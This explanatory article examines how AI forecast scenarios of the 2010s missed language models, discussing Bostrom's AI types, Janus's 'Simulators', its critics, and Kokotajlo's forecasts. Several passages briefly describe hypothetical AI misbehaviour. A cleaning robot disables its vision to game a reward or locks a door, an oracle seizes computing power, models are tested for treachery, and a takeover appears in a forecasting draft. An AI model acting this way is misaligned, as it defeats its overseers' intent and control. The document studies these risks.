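# AI developments that no prevailing forecast scenario anticipated

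## Scenario sets and the ways they can miss a development

In AI forecasting, a scenario is a description of how AI might develop, with or without a probability attached. Governments use scenarios to test policies, and safety researchers use them to decide which dangers to work on. In the 2010s, the widely used scenarios of advanced AI centred on agents that pursue goals and learn by trial and error, and many people expected machines to take over physical work before writing and conversation. Instead, language models came first, learning from text and picking up new tasks from a few lines of instruction, followed by chatbots with hundreds of millions of users. People who study the future of AI disagree about what kind of mistake this was and how much it matters for the scenarios planners use now.

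### Scenarios and dated forecasts

A dated forecast is one claim that anyone can later mark right or wrong, such as "a chatbot will have 100 million weekly users by the end of 2024, 30 per cent". A scenario strings many claims together and usually explains why one leads to the next. If a scenario makes twenty claims, and each has a 90 per cent chance of coming true given that all the earlier ones did, the chance that all twenty come true is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 per cent.

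Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, accepted that drawback when he wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as given, wrote a history of 2023 on top of it, and continued year by year. He made up whatever details he needed, expected the real world to depart from the story quickly, and admitted that the exercise made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked him what narratives offer that bounded, quantitative predictions don't. Kokotajlo called narratives a complement to ordinary forecasting and encouraged people to do both.

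Kokotajlo's main reason for writing a possibility out in full is that doing so changes how likely it looks. Sometimes every step turns out to make sense, and sometimes the plot has holes that the writer can't close. Concrete stories also help people who talk past each other with abstractions like "fast takeoff". Working forwards from the present guards against storytellers' tendency to pick the ending first and arrange the events to reach it. Detail can also raise possibilities the writer hadn't considered, which is probably the most important benefit for judging scenarios, though it came up almost in passing in the interview. Kokotajlo only thought to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings and desires once his story had reached the point where users would be asking them.

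Some scenarios are meant as best guesses, while others only describe possible futures. The UN climate panel's *Fourth Assessment Report* (IPCC, 2007) defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, with no likelihood attached. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also treats likelihoods as out of scope and offers its five futures as tools for stress-testing policy. By contrast, the summary of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, that Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum presents the story as its authors' "best guess". Scenarios without likelihoods are hard to score. Readers can dispute a forecaster's 2 per cent estimate for something that then happened, but if a scenario described it without giving a likelihood, they can only say that the scenario received too little attention.

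### What it takes for a set to be complete

A scenario set is the collection of scenarios that a forecaster, institution or field works with at a given date. The prevailing scenario set is the one that most people planning around AI used at the time. It excludes scenarios that only a few individuals held, because a correct forecast doesn't help planners who never read it. Nobody wrote the prevailing set down in one place, so people have to infer part of it from books, surveys and research agendas, and they can reasonably disagree about what it contained.

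When an institution writes down its scenario set, the selection process is visible. For its first AI scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science drew on more than 70 experts and picked five factors that looked both important and uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. The team gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. It removed those that looked implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This process discarded 27 combinations, and the original 32 had already left out any development that changed something outside the five chosen factors.

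A scenario set's completeness is how much of what could happen it covers, at a level of detail useful for decisions. The level of detail matters, as an argument about nuclear power shows. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s American assessment of accident risks, objected that the list of possible accidents is infinite while any analysis is finite, so the real worry is whatever the analysts haven't thought of. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought this a fair point about the method but a bad argument against building reactors, because every alternative has unlisted scenarios too.

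They defined risk as a set of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do, with i running from 1 to N. To make the set logically complete, they added a catch-all entry, number N + 1, labelled "other", which by definition holds every scenario not already on the list.

Anyone can complete any list by adding an "other" category, which can look like a cheat. Kaplan and Garrick anticipated this objection but saw some value in the move, because it turns a vague worry about the unknown into the question of what probability "other" should get, and people can bring evidence to that question. They pointed out that one piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing of this type has happened yet, or it would be on the list. That is somewhat reassuring about reactors, but less so about AI, where unlisted developments may already have happened.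 Many philosophers doubt that there is any principled way to choose the probability. De Canson (2024) collects their objections in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, but argues that they are no reason to give up catch-alls.

A forecaster who settles on a good probability for "other" still has no estimate of the damage and no idea what to do about it. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by Steele and Stefánsson, gives the example of a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or to buy. Her table has one column for a higher rent, one for the same or a lower rent, and one headed "???". She has no way to tell whether she would prefer "Rent & ???" or "Buy & ???", the two outcomes in the last column. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can even grasp a catch-all that covers all the other ways the world might be, but they see a use for a more modest one that stands for possibilities a person suspects she has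 left out.

Any scenario set can be complete on paper, so a better test is whether its entries are specific enough to change a decision. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) had already relaxed the requirement from all the possible scenarios to at least all the important ones. The entry "AI becomes very capable" covers nearly everything that has happened in AI since 2014, but it would not have helped a planner in 2014 decide whether to prepare schools for software that writes essays or factories for robots. A set can also be thin even when one of its scenarios describes the economy, politics and hardware of 2030 at great length.

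### Four kinds of miss

The tenant's case also shows the different ways a scenario set can go wrong. Suppose she has listed things that might happen to her housing, and then the landlord sells the flat and she has to leave.

Suppose a tenant lists what might happen with her flat, and the landlord then sells it. If nothing on her list covered a sale, this was an omission, meaning that no scenario in the set contained the development, even as an unlikely branch. Steele and Stefánsson describe roughly this case, with a tenant who at first thinks only about the level of the rent. If a sale was on her list, but she gave it one chance in a hundred and never looked at another flat, this was underweighting, meaning that the set contained the development but gave it little probability or attention.

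In an ordering error, two listed developments arrive in the opposite order to the one expected. Suppose a tenant expected her landlord to raise the rent steeply and then sell some years later. She saved for the higher rent and put off looking for another home, but the sale came first. A dating error involves only one listed development, which arrives much earlier or later than expected, as when the tenant expected the sale in five years and it came after five months.

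Errors in timing and order can overlap. If she had put dates on both the rent rise and the sale, and they came in the wrong order, at least one of the dates was also wrong. But wrong dates don't imply a wrong order, because everything on a list can come ten years early in the expected order.

Telling the kinds apart after the fact is harder than defining them. Things with a one-in-a-hundred chance do happen, so one sale can't show that her estimate was too low. To show that she underweighted the sale, a critic needs evidence that was available to her at the time, or a run of similar surprises. Whether she omitted it depends on how broadly one reads her list. An entry such as "I lose the flat" would cover a sale well enough if she were deciding whether to keep some savings for a deposit, but not if she were deciding whether to ask about the landlord's plans. Much of the argument about AI is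 about whether a broad old entry counts as having contained a specific new development.

The type of error matters because it determines the repair. After a dating or ordering error, she can keep her list and redo the timetable, and after underweighting, she can adjust the probabilities. An omission is more worrying because whatever led her to leave out the sale may have led her to leave out other things too.

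### The technology and the events

Four technical terms come up often in this dispute. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. *Reinforcement learning*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it more formally: a model improves its behaviour according to a reward function by interacting with an environment and receiving feedback. The standard example is a program that plays a game against itself repeatedly and receives a reward for each win.

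A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and often trained further afterwards. A neural network is a program that learns patterns from data by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models.

Pre-training is the first training stage of a language model, in which it predicts text from a very large collection, mostly from the internet. According to *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, the model acquires its general capabilities at this stage. Developers then typically fine-tune the model on smaller datasets and adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements.

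In-context learning is when a model performs a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave their model 10 to 100 worked examples, such as English sentences with French translations, then a new case to complete. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a model for each task on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

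The main events run as follows.

- 2014: Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book that sorts possible advanced AI systems into types.
- 2016: AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind trained partly by RL, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the same year researchers survey machine-learning experts on when machines will match people at various tasks.
- 2017: Researchers at Google publish the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models.
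- 2018 to 2020: Transformer language models grow from 100 million weights to 17 billion, by the count of Brown and colleagues, whose own GPT-3 then has 175 billion.
- August 2021: Kokotajlo posts his story of the years to 2026.
- November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- Mid-2024 to late 2025: ChatGPT goes from roughly 200 million weekly users to around 800 million, according to the Government Office for Science.
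- March 2024 to February 2026: The software tasks that leading models can finish on their own about half the time lengthen from about 4 minutes to 12 hours, in figures that the Government Office for Science takes from the evaluator METR.
- July 2026: OpenAI reports more than a billion active users, as in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).
- December 2026: OpenAI puts ChatGPT above 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, a figure that reached Chinese readers through DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

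### Three readings of the record

One reading is that the prevailing scenarios did not include a general system that learns from text, so planners prepared for a different technology. A second is that a minority did foresee what happened, but most planners failed to take up the possibility. A third is that the surprise was about the route to powerful AI, and that the old scenarios' main claims about powerful AI and its dangers still stand.

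These readings differ on whether anyone could have predicted the surprises, especially in-context learning, from the evidence available beforehand. They also differ on whether the misses were omissions, which would favour the first reading, or ordering errors, which the third can accommodate fairly easily. The answers affect how much probability a planner should now leave for developments nobody has listed. They also bear on whether the scenario sets in use in 2026 are better than the ones they replaced or only add the most recent surprise.

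## The view that the scenario sets left out language models

People who think the prevailing scenarios left out language models argue that most people planning around AI hadn't accounted for a system like OpenAI's GPT-3, a text predictor that could write essays, answer questions and play characters. They don't deny that researchers in the 2010s expected machines to use language one day.

### Routes and types in *Superintelligence*

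Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was probably the most influential book of those years on the dangers of advanced AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (Grace, 2014) summarised the book's five routes to an intellect far beyond the human level: AI, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer), improvements to biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations.

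GPT-3 is a form of AI, so whether the book left it out depends on what Bostrom included under "AI". Programmers might write a modest "seed AI" that goes on to improve its own design. They might rerun something like evolution on a computer, though a quick calculation suggested that this would require too much computing power to be feasible for another century. Or they might copy a few key principles from the brain. In an article for The Conversation in September 2014, Bostrom added a mathematical approach based on first principles. He gave AIXI as an example of code that would be superintelligent if it had an unrealistic amount of computing power. AIXI is a mathematical design for an agent that picks the actions it expects to earn the most reward.

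Bostrom said plainly that nobody knew which route would succeed first. None of his routes involved training a neural network to predict what comes next in a huge amount of human writing, so someone who prepared for all of them would still not have prepared for that. GPT-3 could generously be classed as brain-inspired AI because it is a neural network, but his article described the brain as something that "learns through reinforcement learning".

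Experts also disagreed about the routes he did list, so the prevailing view depends partly on which experts are asked. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. By Grace's account, whole brain emulation got 0 per cent among the 100 most cited AI authors and 46 per cent among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability.

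Grace summarised the four types of advanced AI from Bostrom's book in a later instalment, *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. A tool is a system that its designers didn't build to pursue goals, and mapping software is a common example. Grace placed the types on two scales, by how far a system acts on a set of preferences and by how much say humans keep over what it does. A system that argues for one side in one conversation and the other side in the next is hard to place on the first scale.

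### The cleaning robot and the games

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wanted to shift attention from superintelligent agents, which they thought led to needless speculation, to problems that researchers could test experimentally. Their running example was a fictional robot that cleans an office. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. It might throw out something a person wanted because asking about every object takes too long. While learning, it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits that worked in the office might also be dangerous in a factory.

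"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited the growing promise of reinforcement learning (RL) and the trend towards autonomy as reasons why the problems it described would matter more in future. It treated systems that only output a recommendation to people, such as speech systems, as having relatively limited potential for harm. It added that RL agents and supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) weren't the only possible kinds of AI, and that similar issues would probably come up in other kinds. This caveat was sensible, but too general to have led anyone to study text predictors.

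The paper was influential. Sodhani (2018), writing for the Future of Life Institute, still counted it among the most important pieces on AI safety two years later. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind released a set of small test environments for AI safety and tested two RL agents in them.

The leading labs were also building agents. From 2013 DeepMind used RL to train programs on Atari video games, with the score as the reward, and it later built AlphaGo. OpenAI published its technical goals in June 2016. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's non-profit OpenAI wants to build a household robot* reported that they included a robot for common household tasks, an agent that understands language and, following AlphaGo's success, an agent that could win at many different games.

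OpenAI's language goal is the best evidence against this view. The lab planned to build an agent that could perform a complex task described in words and ask for clarification if the task was ambiguous, which describes fairly well how people use ChatGPT. But it also wrote that it knew of no promising algorithms for carrying on a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions, and that it expected to develop new ones. The goal treated conversation as something an agent would eventually do, and nothing in it suggested that a network trained only to predict text would do it first.

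Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in those years, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that the turn to Atari and other games had been a "misstep", which OpenAI also made early on. He was judging with hindsight, and reinforcement learning has returned as a way to train language models further. But his account of what people at the lab were working on and excited about in 2016 fits the documents from the time.

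### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI released the first GPT in June 2018. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes it as a 12-layer transformer. OpenAI pre-trained it as a language model and then fine-tuned it for particular tasks. In the same month, OpenAI presented a team of five reinforcement learning agents for the video game Dota 2, and in April 2019 the team beat OG, the reigning world champions. An observer in 2018 could easily have thought the Dota project was the more likely path to general AI.

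Later in 2018 Google released BERT, another transformer trained on text. Its success set off what *Multimodal Deep Learning* calls a "gold rush" to build ever larger language models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits GPT-2 with showing that one language model might do several tasks without any update to its weights. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with more than 100 times as many weights and 570 gigabytes of training text.

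The basic design had barely changed. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The smallest had 125 million weights and, like the first GPT, 12 layers. The largest had 1,400 times as many weights. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) calls the effect of the larger scale surprising, because GPT-3 could do new tasks from a few examples and GPT-2 mostly couldn't. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data.

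One participant compared the work to a particle accelerator experiment. A few researchers could train an agent to play Atari games, but this work needed teams with different skills to run the experiments, build and maintain the computers, develop the algorithms and keep probing the model for problems. Some of the same researchers moved to language models. Dario Amodei, who was listed first on the cleaning-robot paper, also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper four years later.

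### What each kind of training rewards

The case for omission rests mainly on the difference between what RL and text prediction train a system to do. In RL, the developer adjusts the weights, written θ, to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over everything that might happen when a system with weights θ acts. The rewards depend on the state of the world, which the system's actions change. Suppose the cleaning robot locks the office door. This earns no reward in itself, but it keeps people out, so the floor stays clean and later rewards go up. Training will therefore tend to reinforce locking the door. RL pushes a system towards actions that lead to high reward, including ones that no designer thought of.

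Pre-training a language model instead makes the average log loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The text consists of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, and the sum runs over all of them. For each one, the model takes the preceding tokens as input and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss depends only on the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

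Somebody wrote the text before training began, so nothing the model outputs can change it. If the model makes a bad guess, the next token it has to predict is still the one the author wrote, and no guess can make the rest of the text easier to predict. The network's calculations at one position also feed into its predictions at later positions, and training adjusts them to improve those later predictions too. For this reason, a reader of Janus's essay, discussed below, objected to calling the objective short-sighted. But the network still has no influence over what the text contains.

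The two objectives can also reward different behaviour. Suppose that after a certain phrase writers continue with "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent of the time. A system that earns one point for each correct guess should say "yes" every time. A language model minimises its expected loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of about 0.61. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.99, its average loss would more than double, to about 1.39. A model trained this way learns to match the spread of what people write, including their mistakes and changes of mind.

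Goals enter a language model through text. People in books, emails and forum threads want things and make plans, so predicting what they write next requires some grasp of their goals. A program generates text by sampling a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the prompt and repeating. If the prompt is a general's letter, the continuation will probably contain a general's plans.

One reader gave GPT-3 the opening moves of a chess game, and it produced dozens more. The reader reported that the moves were very good for a while, but then the text drifted into notation that could not occur in a legal game. The model generated both White's attempts to win and Black's attempts to stop White, and it had no stake in who won.

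### Janus's "Simulators"

The fullest argument that the scenarios left out language models is *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus published on the forum LessWrong in September 2022, almost three months before ChatGPT. Janus grants that alignment researchers had good reasons to focus on agents. Theoretical arguments suggested that agents are dangerous whatever their goals, reinforcement learning produces agents and looked like the way to AGI, and agents are so useful that people would probably build them. Janus thought the theoretical arguments still held, but that recent progress had weakened the reasons for expecting agents to come first.

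The essay then tries to fit GPT, Janus's name for any transformer trained to predict the next token, into each of the old types.

A language model like GPT doesn't fit the category of agent, because a single model will produce characters with opposite aims, and each character disappears when the scene changes. Some people tried to keep GPT in the category by calling it an agent whose goal is to predict text. Janus replied that such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict and should resist being switched off. Training rewards neither behavior, because the model's guesses have no consequences there.

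GPT doesn't fit the oracle category either, because an oracle is meant to give true answers, and GPT's training rewards likely text. Given a question, it might answer, add more questions, or continue as though the question came from a short story. Users could get better answers by asking what a super-smart AI would say, which shouldn't be necessary with an oracle. GPT isn't a genie, because following commands is also only one of the many patterns in its training text. Nor is it a tool, since it wasn't built for a specific job.

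Janus traced the habit of treating GPT as an oracle to supervised learning, in which developers train a model to answer self-contained questions correctly. The problem with the agent type was an unstated assumption that the trained system and the acting agent are the same thing. They are nearly the same in AlphaGo, where the trained network is what tries to win at Go. GPT's network is more like a set of physical laws, and the characters in its output are more like objects that move according to those laws, so a character's mistake should not be treated as the network's failure. Janus called the network a simulator and the characters simulacra.

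On this view, a network that predicts well can produce characters with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. Improving the network's predictions doesn't necessarily make any character better at achieving its goal, because a network that accurately predicts a clumsy chess player will play clumsily. The old arguments assumed that more training makes a system better at pursuing its goal. That holds for the cleaning robot, but there's no general reason for it to hold for GPT.

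Janus claimed that before GPT almost nobody had discussed where text prediction would lead if it kept improving. The technique was old. Claude Shannon was generating text from letter statistics by 1951, and in 2015 Karpathy published a popular tutorial on networks that wrote fake Shakespeare one character at a time. In a 2016 paper on the limits of language modelling, researchers at Google Brain reported that bigger models did better, but they had in mind better speech recognition and translation. Janus had trained such networks too, and called it a "huge mistake" never to have asked what would happen if they kept improving. When Janus later asked Karpathy whether he had thought about it at the time, Karpathy said no and seemed just as puzzled about why not.

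The earliest discussion that Janus knew of was a very short forum post from 2019, after GPT-2. Readers pointed out other early posts by the researcher Steve Byrnes, so the claim has to be that "almost nobody" foresaw the shift, rather than nobody. A handful of forum posts barely weakens a claim about what most planners had in mind, but it is important evidence for the rival view that a minority foresaw the shift.

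One passage in the essay fits a different explanation. Janus had assumed that software able to imitate people convincingly would exist one day, but expected it to arrive after superintelligence or through brain emulation. Janus's mistake, at least, was partly about the order of developments. Janus also left out the possibility that learning from text could produce such software at all.

### Scott Alexander's version

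Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, brought the argument to a wider audience in early 2023. He wrote that the pioneers of alignment deliberately began before there was any AI worth aligning, then spent the 2010s arguing over whether agents, genies or oracles would be the safest to build. In his view, the first AI systems interesting enough to worry about were none of these. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a person who had to predict the text of a manuscript as accurately as possible. That person might phone the librarian at Oxford and ask for the wording. GPT might well be able to explain how to phone a librarian, but it just produces its best guess at the text.

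Alexander also extended the argument to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further with human raters who rewarded good answers and penalised bad ones. He had assumed this turned the simulator into something like an oracle or a genie. He came to think the model was still simulating, and that the raters had trained it to play one character, a helpful assistant, all the time. If they had rewarded it for claiming to be Darth Vader, it would claim that just as readily.

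He was much less sure that any of this helps with safety. A simulated agent can have bad goals, and then the familiar worries about agents apply to it. He doubted that thinking of GPT as a simulator gives any useful insight that thinking about agents directly wouldn't. If he's right, the old scenarios were wrong about the mechanism but may not have misled safety researchers very much.

### Is "simulator" the wrong word?

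Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reviewed the essay there and called its core thesis wrong. To him, a simulator predicts what a system will do by stepping a model of it forward in time, and he saw no reason to think GPT does this internally. GPT also has to predict the answers to arithmetic problems and obscure geography questions, which requires solving the problem more than imitating whoever wrote it down. Human actors don't rely purely on imitation either. They think about the historical period, notice which scenes will be hard, and sometimes solve a problem as themselves before working out how the character would say it.

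He had also seen readers draw bad conclusions from the essay. Some argued language models could never beat humans at various tasks because they only simulate humans, but models have since beaten humans at some of those tasks. Others thought scaling up carried no risk because it would only produce more faithful simulations.

Defenders replied that Janus had made no claim about the network's internals. They read the essay as saying that the text is being simulated, one token at a time, and that the network supplies the rule for each step. Janus agreed, and described the essay's content as mostly obvious and uncontroversial. This reading answers the charge that the theory is false, but it also makes the theory much weaker than many readers had supposed.

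The argument about scenario sets doesn't depend on the word "simulator". One commenter agreed with Habryka that language models are predictors but still called them the most surprising AI development of recent years, because copying intelligence from data "would have sounded nuts in 2014". Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thought that talk of simulators gives people a false sense of understanding, but he credited the essay with calling out a "huge miss" by earlier writers on oracles and agents. The essay's account of the history is probably sound, since even critics of its theory accept it.

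Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment, raised a different objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He worried that people would take human ability as a ceiling for systems trained on human text. The internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. Anyone can write such a line by multiplying two primes, but predicting it from left to right requires factoring the product. Similarly, a scientist runs an experiment and writes down the result, while a predictor has to guess it from the methods section. An actress who can predict which errors a person will make is less error-prone than that person. Prediction can therefore demand more intelligence than writing the text did, and Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

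Commenters pointed out that training a system on prediction doesn't settle what kind of system results, and that the claim that prediction is "harder than being an actual human" means little without a stated level of accuracy. No human could predict the whole internet perfectly, but a model can lower its loss a long way without factoring products of large primes. Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading that seems right, in which training keeps rewarding improvement after the model reaches human level.

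His point matters for how dangerous text predictors are. If prediction rewards general problem-solving, a good enough predictor might develop goals of its own, which Janus had assumed it wouldn't. But his argument, made in 2023, is about where this route leads, and it doesn't show that planners had listed the route in 2014.

### Were oracle and genie close enough?

A more difficult objection is that people mostly use ChatGPT as an oracle, which answers questions, or as a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one. Janus conceded much of this even for the models of 2022, which did nothing until a user sent a prompt and then returned text, much like Bostrom's oracle. Versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions behaved like genies. In Grace's summary, Bostrom also allowed that each type could more or less emulate the others, so a mismatch between a system's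 training and its use wouldn't have troubled him much.

Janus replied that this describes how people deploy the model and leaves out what the model is. People worried that the oracle in the old scenarios might really be an agent whose goal is to answer questions, and might grab more computing power to answer them better. A language model gives false answers for the more mundane reason that false statements are often likely text. It may also answer one wording of a question well and another poorly, so a single test can badly underestimate what it can do. Someone prepared for Bostrom's oracle would have watched for hidden plans and might not have thought to try a different prompt.

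The strength of the objection depends on what the list was for. An education ministry that took the oracle entry seriously in 2014, and imagined every pupil owning an oracle, would have had most of the warning it needed about the effect on homework. A safety researcher choosing what to study that year would have learned from the same entry to worry about a machine with a goal, but nothing on the list described a machine that takes on whatever goals its prompt suggests.

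## The view that a minority foresaw what happened

Other people argue that some experts did foresee language models and that planners listened to the wrong ones. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, put this most strongly in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after GPT-3 came out. He wrote that in 2010 nobody expected neural networks to grow to 175 billion weights and develop new abilities along the way, except a few diehards whom the rest of the field had dismissed. Yet he thought this was "easily predicted" for anyone who had listened to "the right people", and he named Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. If he's right, planners could have avoided underweighting language models by reading different people.

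### Kokotajlo's story against events

The most impressive forecast cited for this view is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*. In its version of 2022, the big AI companies have models about the size of GPT-3 that also learn from images, and they fine-tune them to answer questions or hold a conversation. People pay for the chatbots because they're fun, while intellectuals find them shallow. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The forecast also has programmers start linking prompts together into what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies". A user might ask an assistant for a USB stick, for example, and the assistant would pass the job to a smaller routine that compares prices. Developers now call this kind of software an agent framework.

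For 2023 he imagined models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earned the money back within a year or so. He also imagined investors pouring money into apps, most of which didn't work yet. Collier pointed out that OpenAI was taking in more than $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, and that few people in 2021 were predicting anything like that.

His predictions for 2024 are much more mixed. He described the United States and China fighting over chips with export controls and tariffs. This was right, but the American restrictions had already come in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes. In his story, some models write notes to themselves as they work, which researchers now call chain of thought, but they are easily distracted and drift into gibberish. He also expected chatbots to stop growing quickly because most people who wanted one already had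 one, but ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage, but they ran late and the shortage got worse.

In Kokotajlo's story, developers have lost interest by 2025 in making models bigger and want them to run for longer before they answer, which is a good description of what happened. Safety researchers in the story set traps in which a model could benefit from treachery, get confusing results and argue about them, and Collier thought this had also happened a lot in 2025. But Kokotajlo was wrong about how agents would arrive. He expected developers to combine language models with the game-playing systems of the 2010s by training them on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, but it had little to do with later agents, which developers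 trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and web-research problems.

Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that AI assistants would become useful in 2026 and that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly, but that economic growth would not have sped up. Kokotajlo now thinks he slightly underestimated how far AI would spread, and OpenAI's report of more than a billion users in July 2026 supports this.

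The story's biggest miss was its forecast about propaganda. In it, governments, companies and political campaigns train models from 2024 on to change people's opinions, using the audience's reactions as the reward. By 2026 the internet has split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" with its own email, social network and payment system. When Collier asked about this early in 2026, Kokotajlo said he had basically missed it, though he had "huge error bars" on how much AI propaganda there was, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He suspected he had extrapolated from the politics of 2021, when many technology companies were openly on the left and moderated content accordingly. That later went out of fashion, and some of the companies switched sides.

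### Grading the story

A forum post, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), scored 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share that were completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The post judged that the technical predictions had done better than the social ones and that Kokotajlo had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

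These numbers are less reliable than they look. The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and "the hype is building" counted as a prediction. The wrong predictions were all at least fairly speculative, so including the easy ones could only raise the total. One of the three predictions that most impressed the grader was that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. Collier told Kokotajlo that some companies did, and Kokotajlo agreed.

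I wouldn't make too much of the exact score, though.

Even by a strict standard, Kokotajlo correctly predicted the progression from text predictors to chatbots, written-out reasoning and agents, along with the rough dates.

The published story also leaves out an AI takeover. Kokotajlo explained in a later note that his unfinished draft of 2027 included one, and that he had stopped because he found it difficult to write. He wanted this on record because he suspected that many readers who thought such things were more than twenty years away had found the story roughly right without noticing where it was heading. If so, even people who read an accurate forecaster could miss much of his warning.

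### What people wrote before GPT-3

Kokotajlo posted his story fifteen months after GPT-3 and started from a language model that already worked, so the story isn't evidence that anyone foresaw the turn to language models. That evidence has to come from earlier forecasts, and each of those was right about only part of what happened.

Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has the most striking record on dates. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as his average estimate, with a 90 per cent chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. His forecast has barely changed since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now defines the target as an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do.

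But the machine Legg had in mind in 2009 was very different from GPT-3. He thought computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He looked to the brain for these algorithms and thought it a sensible design for AGI, with reinforcement learning underneath. He guessed that within ten years some kind of generative model, meaning one that learns to reproduce the patterns in its input, could stand in for the cortex. That was the closest he came to language models, and none of the techniques he listed dealt specifically with text. A planner who relied on his forecast would have had a good idea of when to worry but would have prepared for a different kind of system.

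Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, came closer on the training method. At a conference in 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in unlabelled data, was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) explained this ranking by how much information each method provides. A reward provides a few bits now and then, a human label provides perhaps 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting part of the raw input from the rest provides millions. A large network needs a lot of information to learn from, so most of it has to come from prediction.

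This is a good explanation of why pre-training works, and he gave it about a year and a half before the first GPT. But his main example was predicting the next frames of a video, and the method he called extremely promising was the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them. He included text only as one of many things with blanks to fill in, and the abstract of his 2016 talk, *Predictive Learning*, mentions it after images and videos. He wanted to build an agent that uses its predictions to plan. Someone who took the cake analogy seriously in 2016 would probably have expected machines to understand falling objects before they could write essays.

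By February 2019, the month GPT-2 was announced, LeCun was predicting that the next revolution would come from "self-supervised learning with massive amounts of data and very large networks", according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). Self-supervised learning is his newer name for the same idea, in which the data supplies its own labels. His prediction describes GPT-3 very well, but he never came to see language models as the end goal. His 2018 talk *Learning World Models* presented models of the world as the next step, and by 2025 he was publicly arguing for moving beyond large language models.

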